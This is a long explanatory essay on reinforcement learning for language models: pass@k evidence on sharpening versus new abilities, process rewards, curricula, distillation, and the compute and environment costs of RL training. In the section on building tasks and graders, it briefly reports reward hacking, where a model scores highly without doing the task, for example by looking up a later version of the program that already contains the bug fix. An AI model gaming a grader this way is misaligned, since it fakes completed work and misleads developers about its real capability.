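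Reward training can raise a model's success rate on a single attempt while lowering its chance of solving a problem at least once in many attempts. For example, a base model might solve one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time. Its pass@1 is 16%, but its pass@256 is above 99%, because in 256 attempts it will almost certainly solve both problems at least once. If reward training raises the success rate on the first problem to 90% and lowers the rate on the second to zero, pass@1 rises to 45% and pass@256 falls to 50%.

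Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. According to Clay and colleagues, reward-trained models did better when k, the number of attempts per problem, was small, but the base models caught up as k increased. On this view, reward training reduces the number of attempts a model needs without extending the range of problems it can solve.

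Later measurements in mathematics largely agree. Cai and colleagues applied ordinary reward training to five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and found that average pass@256 on three mathematics benchmarks fell by 0.5 percentage points. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Gemma models on 48,000 mathematics problems. The most common result was a higher pass@1 with a lower pass@1024. They also classified the strategies a Qwen model used on 240 questions and found that the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66.

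The change from base model to reward-trained model can also be very small. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a base model write solutions to 120 AIME problems, but substituted the reward-trained model's top-ranked token wherever the two models' top-ranked tokens differed. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, raised the success rate from 10.0% to 18.4%, compared with 19.3% for the reward-trained model. Forcing only the first word to be "Alright", the reward-trained model's usual first word, raised the base model's rate to 13.2%.

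But these few choices did not simply strengthen the base model's own preferences. When Zhang and colleagues used the base model's preferred token at the points of disagreement, the success rate reached only 14.7%. They also tested sharpening directly, with a sampler that weights each response by the fourth power of its probability. If one response is three times as likely as another under the base model, the sampler makes it 81 times as likely. This raised scores by about two to four points on an easier benchmark but gave no consistent gain on the AIME. The sampler worked poorly on long solutions, and more of its responses ended without an answer, so a better one might recover more of the gain.

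The experiment also suggests that reward training reduces variety more than necessary. The two models had almost the same success rate in one attempt, but within 256 attempts, the model with substituted tokens solved 67.5% of the problems and the reward-trained model solved 61.4%.

Some results suggest that reward training can produce new abilities. After training only on mathematics, Cheng and colleagues' Qwen model improved on BoxNet, a task from another domain that the base model rarely solved. Its pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. In their study of strategies, 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that was absent from the base model's 16 responses to the same question. On one programming question, all 16 base responses compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the 16 trained responses used binary search. Cheng and colleagues also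 cite Liu and colleagues (2025), who reported that prolonged reward training broadened the range of problems a model solved.

Neither finding proves that the abilities were absent before training. A strategy that the base model uses 3% of the time has a 61% chance of not appearing in 16 responses. If training raises the success rate on a problem from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, the chance of solving it within 1,024 attempts rises from about 10% to 64%, even though the model could already solve it occasionally. Cheng and colleagues themselves prove that a shift between existing strategies can raise or lower pass@k.

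Clay and colleagues dispute the sharpening view more directly. When they gave partial credit for intermediate steps on the AIME problem, the unmodified model's success rate rose from 3.9% to 92.2%, and some of its solutions combined steps differently from the worked solution used for priming. This shows that the limit they saw with outcome rewards was partly due to the reward. But the unmodified model already solved the problem occasionally, and the version trained against the answer still never solved it.

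Part of the disagreement comes from the word "ability". A language model gives every possible response a nonzero probability, so in a strict sense reward training can only change the probabilities of responses that were already possible. The practical question is whether it can raise the success rate on a problem from negligible to usable. The evidence from mathematics suggests that ordinary training with outcome rewards seldom does this for the hardest problems. BoxNet shows one way it can happen. What the model learned from mathematics raised its success rate on BoxNet, even though it received no rewards for BoxNet. If a similar problem were in the training set, such a rise could make rewards frequent enough to learn from. The worst-case theorems leave out this kind of transfer because their hard prompts have nothing useful in common.

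Another way is to return to imitation where rewards fail. Cai and colleagues used 256 attempts per problem to find problems at or just beyond the limit of what a model could solve. They trained the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 of these problems, resumed reward training, and repeated the cycle three times. Average pass@256 ended 9.8 percentage points above the base models and 10.3 points above ordinary reward training. This suggests that a few dozen well-chosen problems with demonstrations can make more problems accessible to reward training. It doesn't show that rewards alone can extend a model's range, because the teacher's solutions came from outside the model.

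## Making the feedback denser

Training on outcome rewards stalls when nearly every attempt fails, because the learner gets almost no information from a failed attempt. Developers can provide more information per episode by scoring each step or having a teacher judge every token. They can also choose problems and starting points from which the learner sometimes succeeds. Each method needs something that plain reward training doesn't, and this requirement often limits its use in practice.

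### A score for every step

If a bell rings after each correct turn our driver makes, every failed drive rules out one option at one junction. A route of H junctions with A options each has H(A − 1) wrong options, so she arrives after at most

H(A − 1) + 1

drives, including the successful one. With 20 junctions and three options, that is 41 drives, compared with up to 3.5 billion if she learns only whether she arrived.

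Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove a similar result for their linear model of text generation. The process reward is 1 as long as the text so far matches the right response, and 0 otherwise. When the model's own response is wrong, their algorithm builds the right one token by token. At each position it draws tokens, half of them from the base model and half at random, until the checker accepts one. In the worst case, this takes on the order of

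(HA + 1/ε)/γ²

reward queries, compared with (A^H + 1/ε)/γ² for outcome rewards.

A better base model reduces the factor A. Suppose the model gives the right next token a probability of at least γ = 0.1 after any correct beginning. Then about ten draws per position are enough, whatever the vocabulary size. With H = 1,000, A = 100,000 and ε = 0.05, the number of queries falls from about ten billion to about one million. With an outcome reward, the same model would have to get 1,000 tokens right in a row, which could have a probability as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

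Such a checker is hard to find. One that recognises every correct beginning is nearly an expert, because anyone could use it to build a complete demonstration by trying tokens at each step and keeping one it accepts. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also concede that their combination of pretraining and process rewards does not outperform well-tuned supervised training on the same number of labelled examples.

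*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) describes an early experiment on mathematics by Lightman and colleagues, who had people judge each step of a model's solutions and trained a verifier to predict those judgments. Performance was about 8% better with this verifier than with one trained only on whether final answers were correct.

### When the checker makes mistakes

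A trained verifier makes errors that can accumulate over a long response. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) studies this in text generation, without further training. The aim is to draw responses from the base model but favour the good ones. One method draws complete responses and rejects most of the bad ones. The computation it needs is proportional to the coverage coefficient for whole responses, which can be 2^H even if the target never makes a single token more than twice as likely as the base model does. The other method uses a verifier to steer each token. If the verifier is perfect, this method needs computation only of order H in this example.

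Zhu and Lu (2026) prove in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* that any method without guidance along the way needs an exponential amount of work in the worst case. Poor guidance can lead to the same result.

Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues show how a small verifier error accumulates over a long response. Suppose the base model writes the letters a, b and c at random, and a response is acceptable if it contains no c. The verifier rates texts ending in a 10% too highly and makes no other mistakes. Steering the model with this verifier produces an a about 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. Over 100 letters the difference is hard to notice, but over 10,000 it amounts to about 238 extra a's, nearly five standard deviations. The texts are all still acceptable, but the error changes how often each one appears.

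A delay in the verifier's score can lower the reward itself. In another example, each token is 0 or 1 and the reward is the share of 1s. An ideal sampler, which balances reward against staying close to the base model, writes a 1 about 73% of the time. If the score always comes one token late, both options for the next token get the same score, and the sampler writes a 1 only half the time.

The late score still shows whether the *previous* token was good, so Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues let the sampler erase tokens as well as add them, with probabilities that depend on the verifier and the base model. They prove that for a broad class of verifier errors, this backtracking keeps accuracy from declining as responses get longer. It takes more steps than generating without erasing, but the number of steps grows only polynomially with length.

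Zhu and Lu analyse a method that keeps many partial responses at once and repeatedly replaces the less promising ones with copies of the more promising ones. They measure the verifier's *Bellman error*, which is how far its score for a partial response differs from the average of its scores one step later. If this error is at most of order 1/T for a response of T steps, the computation needed is polynomial in T. The error must be this small because errors can multiply across steps. An error of 1% at each of 100 steps can multiply to a factor of at most about 2.7, while an error of 10% can multiply to nearly 14,000. Backtracking tolerates larger errors from one step to the next if the verifier's scores always stay close to the true values, because the errors then do not accumulate.

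### When a total is nearly as informative

Scoring every step is expensive, and in some environments a learner can work out the step scores from totals. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, consider a learner with a fixed set of recorded episodes, each with only its total reward. The learner looks for a function that assigns a reward to each state and action so that the sums match the recorded totals. It then uses this function as a process reward in any standard algorithm. The additional error is of order

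H^(3/2) · √(C · log|𝓡|/n),

where n is the number of episodes and 𝓡 is the class of candidate reward functions. C is the *state-action concentrability*, the largest factor by which any policy under consideration visits a state and action more often than the recordings do.

A reward function's errors may cancel out on the recorded drives. For example, it could give too much reward for the first half of every drive and too little for the second half, and still match all the totals. On a new route, the two errors might add up instead.

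Jia, Rakhlin and Xie show that shared junctions limit how far these errors can cancel. Suppose many drives pass through the same bridge. Once a driver is on it, her route onwards doesn't depend on how she got there, so the recordings combine different first halves with different second halves. If the error in the first half varied much from route to route, the second half couldn't cancel it every time, and some totals would fail to match. So at every junction the recordings visit often, the learned rewards for each half must be nearly right, apart from a constant added to one half and subtracted from the other.

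*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) extends the comparison to a learner that collects its own episodes. If the value functions have d parameters and satisfy Bellman completeness, the learner needs on the order of C_cov·d·H³/ε² episodes, where C_cov is the coverability, here measured over state-action pairs. This is only about H times as many as a comparable algorithm needs with process rewards. But the learner has to fit rewards and values together. If it fits the rewards first and then plans with them, it may keep returning to places where it learns nothing new, and in that case no number of episodes is enough.

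The same paper also proves that, in a family of problems with only two steps and known transitions, a learner needs about d²/ε² episodes with process rewards but a number exponential in d with outcome rewards.

A simplified example shows how two steps can be enough. Suppose the learner sets 20 switches and then receives two rewards. The first is half the share of switches that are right. The second is half the share that are wrong, except that it is 1/2 if every switch is right. The total is therefore 1 if every switch is right and 1/2 otherwise. A learner that sees the first reward can flip one switch at a time and keep the changes that raise it, so it needs at most 21 attempts, while one that sees only the total has to search about a million combinations.

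The two results are compatible because this example has a coverability of about a million. There are that many possible actions, and for each one, some policy takes it with certainty. The problem is easy because of the structure of the rewards, which is lost when the rewards are added up. When coverability is low, the learner doesn't need that structure, because it can gather data on everything that matters.

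Language models are usually in the unfavourable case. As Jia, Rakhlin and Xie point out, when the actions are tokens, the state contains all the text so far. Covering every final state then means covering every complete response, so C can grow exponentially with response length. Their theorem still holds, but it no longer guarantees that totals are nearly as good as step scores. Even with a perfectly learned reward function, the learner still has to search. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's lower bound applies to queries to a learned reward model just as it does to queries to the true one.

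### Step scores computed from outcomes

A developer without a step checker can estimate step scores by having a policy μ finish a response many times from a given point. The share of those attempts that succeed measures how promising that point is. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie prove that it matters which quantity the learner then uses as its reward.

Suppose a left turn at the start leads to a road where every continuation succeeds 90% of the time. A right turn leads to a junction where one option always succeeds and the other always fails. The best route is to turn right and then take the option that always succeeds. Let μ choose at random, so that it succeeds 90% of the time after a left turn, 50% after a right turn and 70% overall.

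| Route | Sum of success rates after each turn | Sum of changes in success rate | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then either option | 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 | 0.2 + 0 = 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Right, then the good option | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 | −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3 | 1 |

A learner that adds up success rates prefers the worse route, because it is rewarded twice for being in a promising place. An action's *advantage* is the change in success rate it causes. The advantages along a whole route sum to the route's true success rate minus μ's overall rate of 0.7. Maximising this sum is therefore the same as maximising success, whatever policy μ is.

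Estimating a success rate near one half to within 0.05 takes about 100 trials at each point. If μ almost never succeeds, the advantages are too small to measure. In the binary tree with 20 turns, the correct first turn raises a random driver's success rate by about one in a million. Estimated step scores can improve credit assignment once successes occur, but they can't replace a checker that recognises a good step before any attempt has succeeded.

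### Letting the learner's own results choose the problems

A model also wastes effort training on problems it can already solve. In *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I*, Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove how much a model can save by using its own results to choose what to train on, a method they call *autocurriculum*.

Their first setting is imitation with a teacher who writes worked solutions and a program that checks final answers. The algorithm, AutoTune, uses boosting, a classical method for combining several mediocre predictors into a good one:

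1. It trains a model to about 75% accuracy on a small set of worked solutions.
2. It runs all the models trained so far on new problems and checks their answers.
3. It asks the teacher for solutions mainly to problems where the models' joint vote is wrong or in doubt.
4. It trains another model on these solutions, adds it to the group and returns to step 2.

The group's error shrinks by a constant factor per round, so the number of rounds grows only with log(1/ε). For deterministic models, the number of worked solutions needed falls from about log|Π|/ε to about log|Π|·log(1/ε). With 2²⁰ candidate policies and an error of 1%, it falls from about 1,400 to about 64, ignoring constants and further logarithmic factors. AutoTune still needs about 1,400 problems, but for most of them it uses the program's check instead of a solution from the teacher.

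The learner needs fewer worked solutions only when the goal is accurate final answers. If every step has to match the teacher's, the learner again needs about log|Π|/ε worked solutions, because the program can't detect a wrong step that leads to a right answer.

In the second setting, a base model replaces the teacher. Let C_seq be the coverage coefficient, so that the base model writes the right solution at least once in C_seq attempts on average. Without a curriculum, the learner makes about C_seq attempts at every training problem and trains on the successes. The totals are

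- without a curriculum: C_seq · log|Π|/ε
- with autocurriculum: C_seq · log|Π| · log(1/ε) + log|Π|/ε.

For C_seq = 100 and the same class and error as before, this reduces the number of attempts from about 140,000 to about 7,800. The learner needs only a few attempts to find out whether it can already solve a problem, and it searches for solutions only to the far fewer problems selected for training. The policy gradient bound in the previous section separates 1/α from 1/ε for a similar reason, since that learner makes extra attempts only after a mistake.

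Practical systems already use rough versions of this idea. DAPO, a method related to GRPO, discards problems on which a group of attempts all succeed or all fail.

Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues assume a perfect answer checker and a base model that covers the right solution to every problem. Where coverage fails, their method stops work on the problem, so it makes reward training more efficient without extending it to problems the base model doesn't cover. It also returns a group of models that vote, which takes more compute to run than a single model. They don't address whether training on easier problems can build coverage of harder ones, leaving that to a follow-up paper.

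### Starting partway along a demonstration

A demonstration can also supply the starting states needed by PSDP, the algorithm that learns the last decision first. Suppose our driver has a recording of an expert's route through the binary tree that shows the junctions but not the turns. If she works backwards from the last junction, a route of H turns with A options each takes at most H·A attempts instead of A^H. For 20 two-way turns, that is at most 40 attempts instead of about a million.

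The starting point can move back in larger steps if the learner already has some skill. The driver described earlier, who picks the right turn 80% of the time, needs about 2×10¹⁹ attempts to complete a route of 200 junctions. If she starts ten junctions from the end, she succeeds about once in nine attempts. If she practises each stretch until it is reliable and then moves back another ten junctions, the first successes on all 20 stretches take about 190 attempts in total. The practice takes additional attempts, but no stage requires an exponential search.

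Salimans and Chen (2018) used this method in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*. Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game in which a player must make long sequences of moves between rewards. Their agent began near the end of one recorded game, and they moved its starting point earlier whenever it matched the recorded score often enough. It eventually scored 74,500 points, more than the demonstration.

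Using the demonstration this way instead of copying it lets the learner do better than the demonstration and practise recovering from its own mistakes. But the learner explores mainly near the recorded path, so it may never find a better route that begins elsewhere. PSDP's guarantee is limited in the same way by its starting states.

The method requires a way to put the learner into a chosen state. This is easy with a language model, since the developer only has to put the first part of a worked solution after the problem. It is harder to obtain worked solutions for enough problems that the model eventually learns to start new problems without help.

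### A teacher that scores every token

In on-policy distillation, the teacher reads the student's answer and computes, for each token y_t, the probability it would have given that token after the same preceding text. The student's score for the token is

log π_teacher(y_t) − log π_student(y_t).

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the score is about −3.7, and training makes the token less likely. If both give it 0.9, the score is 0. An answer of 1,000 tokens yields 1,000 scores, even if it is unfinished or wrong. The teacher only has to score the student's tokens, which is much faster than generating its own.

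The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares this with reward training. Both runs started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, which had already learned from larger models' answers.

| Training | AIME 2024, one attempt | AIME 2024, solved within 64 attempts | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.0% | 90.0% | |
| Reward training | 67.6% | 90.0% | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 93.3% | 1,800 |

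Distillation gave a better result with a tenth of the computation. The middle column is weaker evidence that distillation also extended the range of problems the model could solve, because the difference is only one problem out of 30.

*On-Policy Distillation* (Thinking Machines Lab, October 2025) compares the training needed to find a policy with the training needed to copy it. The lab first trained a model with reinforcement learning, then used it to teach a fresh copy of the original model. The student reached the teacher's level in seven to ten times fewer updates than reinforcement learning had taken and, by the lab's estimate, with 50 to 100 times less computation. Both models had the same architecture and starting point, so neither size nor prior knowledge explains the difference.

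Neither comparison counts the training needed to produce the teacher. In the second experiment, a developer who wanted only one model would have saved nothing, because the reward training had to come first. Distillation is worthwhile when a strong model already exists or when one teacher can train many students. It can't by itself explain where the first strong model comes from. The theory of imitation also gives no general guarantee that distillation needs fewer episodes than behaviour cloning, although it can need fewer with some noisy teachers.

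### A model that learns from its own hindsight

A model may be able to act as its own teacher if it gets extra information after an attempt. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) develop this idea in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*. For example, the model writes a program and receives an error message. The same model then recomputes the probabilities for each token in the program, this time with the message in its context. If the message shows that a loop runs one step too far, the tokens that set the loop's limit become less likely. Training then moves the model's probabilities without the message towards those it computed with the message.

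This method uses the feedback that a plain policy gradient ignores when the reward is 0. It requires one more pass over the attempt, but no separate teacher or human labels. If the environment reports only pass or fail, a successful attempt at the same problem can replace the error message, though that requires at least one success. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues report that, on difficult programming problems with pass-or-fail rewards, training on a single problem with this method needed about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling to find a solution equally reliably.

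In this method, the model's ability to interpret feedback limits how good the teacher can be. A model that can't work out what an error message implies will give almost the same probabilities with and without the message, so the student has almost nothing to learn.

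## What the gap implies for the speed of training capable agents

A method that needs a million times as many samples doesn't necessarily take a million times as long. Training episodes require computing, waiting time and work to build the tasks, and each of these grows differently as tasks get longer. Disagreements about how quickly reinforcement learning can produce capable agents are largely about these requirements.

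### The price of a million episodes

The computing cost is roughly

cost = number of episodes × steps per episode × price per step.

Suppose a developer trains a language model on a million episodes of a million tokens each, the length Ord guessed for software tasks that take a person an hour or more. The episodes would total 10¹² tokens, but pass-or-fail rewards would provide at most a million bits of information, and only about 11,000 if the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts. A million episodes is realistic. In the mathematics experiments of Cheng and colleagues, each run used 8,192 attempts per update for 200 updates, or about 1.6 million in total, though no attempt was longer than 16,384 tokens.

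To estimate the cost, we can assume the model uses 100 billion parameters for each token. Writing a token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about six more. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, from the research institute Epoch AI, assumes that chips run at 5% to 20% of peak speed in reinforcement learning and 15% to 35% in pretraining. The table uses 10% for reinforcement learning and 25% for pretraining, with a chip that peaks at about 10¹⁵ operations per second and an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour.

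| | Reward training | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 1 trillion | 30 trillion |
| Arithmetic operations | 8×10²³ | 1.8×10²⁵ |
| Chip-hours | 2.2 million | 20 million |
| Cost | $4.5 million | $40 million |
| Most information available | 10⁶ bits | 9×10¹³ bits |

The last row uses Ord's figures of one bit per episode and 3 bits per token of text. Pretraining offers about ten million times as much information per dollar, yet the reward training costs only a ninth as much. The calculation leaves out the extra computation for very long contexts, which could raise the cost of reward training considerably. The cost also rises quickly with task difficulty. If episodes become ten times longer and the model needs ten times as many, the cost rises from $4.5 million to $450 million.

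### Waiting for long episodes

A developer can run thousands of episodes at once, but this doesn't make any single episode shorter. At 100 tokens per second, an episode of a million tokens takes almost three hours. If each update waits for a fresh batch, 200 updates take about 23 days.

That is manageable, but some tasks depend on events outside the computer. If an agent has to wait a week for a laboratory result or a customer's reply, 200 updates take nearly four years, however many copies work in parallel. Ord's essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative cites the writer Steve Newman, who points out that an agent trained on month-long projects would learn very slowly, because each month of work would yield only one bit of information.

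An agent may finish a person's week of programming in hours, so the time a person needs for a task doesn't determine the length of an episode. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) considered training on tasks that last several years at human speed. She expected that the model would have to run thousands of steps per second, and that interaction with people could supply only a tiny part of its experience. A simulator can provide this speed for software, but a biology laboratory or a company's customers are much harder to simulate accurately.

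### Building tasks and graders

Somebody also has to build the tasks. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at companies that sell training environments. An environment might be a working copy of a spreadsheet program, where the agent's task is to build a particular table and a grader checks the result. The interviewees said a task usually costs $200 to $2,000. A replica of a simple website costs around $20,000, while a good replica of a complex product such as Slack can cost about $300,000.

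With 128 attempts at each task, a million episodes require about 7,800 tasks. At these prices, the tasks cost between $1.6 million and $16 million, compared with $4.5 million for computing in the example above. Cheaper tasks can cost more overall if their graders are faulty, because the computing spent on them is wasted. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Mechanize, a company that builds environments, that developers spend about $2,400 on computing for each task.

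The interviewees described quality control as the main bottleneck. A model may get a high score without doing the task, for instance by looking up a later version of the program that already contains the bug fix. Builders have to revise a grader many times to prevent this. Several interviewees also wanted a pass rate of at least 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, which is an application of the 1/α rule. One suggested that a developer might discard a task once the pass rate reaches about 70%. An improving model therefore needs a continual supply of harder tasks.

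For the largest developers, tasks still cost much less than computing. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year. They put OpenAI's projected 2026 spending on computing for research and development at about $19 billion.

### Cotra's horizon assumption

Concern about slow feedback is older than the current training methods. In 2020, Cotra tried to estimate how much computation it would take to train a model that could transform the economy. Her formula was

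training computation = F × H × K·P^α.

Here F is the number of operations the model performs per second of experience, P is its number of parameters, and K·P^α is the number of data points a model of that size needs. H is the *effective horizon length*, the amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change has made the model better. H is measured in time, unlike the effective horizon of Laidlaw and colleagues, which is a number of decisions.

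Cotra gives the example of a model learning to play an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She assumes 3 billion parameters, 10¹¹ operations per second and a horizon of one hour. With K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, training takes about 2×10²⁵ operations, which she priced at $200 million. With a horizon of one second, the same formula gives a cost of about $60,000.

For a transformative model, she considered horizons from one second to several years plausible and called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. Her median estimates ranged from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ operations depending on the horizon. Most of that range arises because a year is about 30 million times as long as a second.

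She took long horizons seriously because such a model might have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Evolution selected people for this ability over whole lifetimes, so testing for it might take months or years of experience per data point. But she gave reasons why the horizon could be shorter. People can demonstrate or reward steps that pay off much later, and a model can combine many short steps of reasoning into a long one. The hard part of a long task may also be short. OpenAI's program for the computer game Dota reached strong play with a horizon of about two minutes, although a typical game lasted about 20 minutes.

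In Cotra's formula, computation grows in proportion to the horizon. The binary tree shows that the growth can be exponential when the learner has to search from scratch. But a pretrained model that often succeeds may need few episodes, however long they are. Because the formula has no term for the initial pass rate, it can overestimate or underestimate the computation needed.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) gives the median date in Cotra's report as 2050. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* cites a later comparison with actual data, which found that effective compute (computation adjusted for better algorithms) had grown faster each year than Cotra assumed. Because this growth could also explain faster progress than she forecast, such progress is weak evidence that her long horizons were wrong.

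### Ord's scaling estimate

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Ord later estimated the returns to reward training by comparing two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. One plots accuracy on the AIME against the computing used for reward training. The other plots it against *inference compute*, the computing a finished model uses while it works on a problem. Over a hundredfold increase in computing, accuracy rose from about 33% to 66% with more training, and from about 20% to 80% with more inference.

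The training curve is about half as steep as the inference curve on a logarithmic scale, so the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases in training. By this estimate, a developer needs about 10,000 times as much reward training to match the gain from 100 times as much inference. A later chart for o3 is roughly consistent with this, showing a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training.

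Ord then applied the rule to the improvement from one generation of models to the next. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times as much pretraining compute. Earlier estimates suggest that matching one of these steps through inference alone would take about 1,000 times as much inference compute. By Ord's rule, getting the same improvement from reinforcement learning would take a millionfold increase in training compute.

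Developers could accept poor returns from reinforcement learning as long as it was a small part of total training compute. If it uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total by about 9%. If it uses as much as pretraining, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord inferred from a chart shown at the launch of xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025 that the model's reinforcement learning had used about as much compute as its pretraining. He expected that another tenfold increase might bring one more jump in reasoning ability, and that it would then be "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

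Ord's estimate depends on a few points read from charts whose horizontal axes have no numbers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) makes this objection and adds that the slope can change with the algorithm. In one published comparison at much smaller scale, a newer method had more than twice the slope of GRPO. If a better method doubled the slope in OpenAI's charts, the factor of 10,000 would fall to 100. Epoch AI also thinks OpenAI had little reason to make reward training efficient when it was such a small share of the cost.

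The comparison comes from *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), which fits pass rates with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

C is the computing spent on reward training, R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the value of C at which the model has made half its total gain, and B determines how sharply the curve rises. On a logarithmic scale, the middle of the curve is nearly straight. A slope measured there is too high for the beginning and the end, so it can't safely be used to predict the result of a millionfold increase in computing. Ord himself assumes that the straight lines in OpenAI's charts are the middle of such curves. If so, extending them may even overstate what much more reward training can achieve.

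### Patel's comparison with people

Patel (June 2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, estimates that a person encounters about 200 million tokens of language before adulthood, whereas frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. That is 50,000 times as much at 10 trillion tokens and a million times as much at 200 trillion. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, and Patel argues that self-driving systems need at least 1,000 times as much data, even counting the teenager's previous 16 years.

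Most of those tokens are pretraining text, so this is mainly evidence that current models learn inefficiently by imitation. Patel argues that the problem carries over to reward training. The model must start with some chance of success, so developers pay hundreds of experts in each field for examples, explanations and grading criteria. With GRPO, the model then attempts a single task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might practise a textbook problem once or twice.

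Patel also considers whether larger models could close the gap, since they learn more from each token. In the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) fitted to language models, the avoidable loss is the sum of a term for the number of parameters N and a term for the number of tokens D:

A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28.

When a developer splits a fixed amount of computing optimally between model size and data, the first term is about 0.82 times the second. An infinitely large model would remove the first term, so the second could grow by a factor of 1.82 without raising the total. D could then shrink by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, which is far too little to explain a ratio of 50,000.

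But the two learners in this comparison don't start with the same knowledge. A person who learns to drive already recognises roads, pedestrians and moving objects. Dubey and colleagues (2018) tested how much such knowledge matters by changing the graphics of a simple video game so that players could no longer recognise objects such as ladders and enemies. People took more than 20 minutes to finish the changed game, compared with under two minutes for the original.

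Children also receive much more than language. By one estimate, the eyes of a 12-year-old have sent the brain about 2.4×10¹⁵ bits, around 15 times the information in a large text corpus. Patel replies that blind and deaf people develop the same general intelligence with much less sensory data. This is a strong argument against the claim that the volume of sensory data explains human learning. It doesn't show that a model should need only 200 million tokens, because even a person without sight or hearing learns by moving, touching and choosing what to investigate.

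Developers have also had little reason to economise on text, since using more of it is often cheaper than getting a model to learn more from each page. Some algorithms learn much more from limited experience. EfficientZero V2 (Wang and colleagues, 2024) learns a model of a game and uses it to plan. After about two hours of play per game, its average score across 26 Atari games was above the human baseline. But it failed badly at some games that require long exploration, scoring 100 on Private Eye compared with about 70,000 for people. It also uses more computing for each hour of play, so needing less experience does not necessarily make training cheaper.

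### Better starting points and many copies

Ord's slope also depends on the model that enters reward training. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, measured this in chess, where they could repeat both pretraining and post-training many times. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, trained them on examples of reasoning, and then rewarded them only when they got every move of a puzzle right.

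Over the range tested, each tenfold increase in reward training added roughly the same number of percentage points. That gain grew about linearly with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. For a 20-million-parameter model, the best share of compute for reward training rose from 5% of a small compute budget to 32% of a large one. In a check on mathematics, a 1-billion-parameter language model also improved faster from rewards when it had more pretraining.

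In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush describes a similar result for a commercial coding model, where lower pretraining loss improved performance after reward training. These findings fit the theory of coverage, and they mean that a slope measured on o1 and o3 may not apply to a model with a better base. But in the chess experiments, reward training barely raised the larger models' chance of solving a puzzle within 16 attempts, and more pretraining often raised it further. Part of the improvement in single attempts may therefore not continue.

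A developer also pays for training only once. If the million episodes above cost $4.5 million in computing and $16 million in tasks, training costs about 20 cents per use when spread over 100 million uses of the finished model. Patel himself argues that a person who had to read every public program on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer would never earn back the cost, but that a developer can recover the cost of training a model this way because many copies can work at the same time.

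Inference costs don't spread out in this way, and Ord considers them the more lasting burden. Reward training teaches models to use long chains of reasoning, which makes each use more expensive. In the abstract of his preprint, *How well does reinforcement learning scale?* (2025), Ord predicts that most future gains from this kind of training will require many times more reasoning tokens.

Epoch AI agrees that harder tasks need long outputs but points out that the cost of a given level of ability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult math problems, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to reach 27% in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more each, so the total price fell only threefold in those eight months, or about fivefold a year. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, because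 small models trained to copy larger ones do unusually well on them.

### The record up to October 2026

If poor returns from rewards were slowing AI development as a whole, general measures of ability should show it. METR, a research organisation, measures the length of tasks that a model completes with 50% success, where length is the time a skilled person needs. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. METR (March 2026) later corrected recent values downward by up to 20%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

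That is over four times GPT-5's value, and METR tested the newer model only seven months after GPT-5's release. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so we can't tell from this series whether the pace has changed since. The tasks also come largely from software and research engineering, where graders are easiest to build, so a long horizon on them doesn't show that agents can manage a month-long project with no clear test of success.

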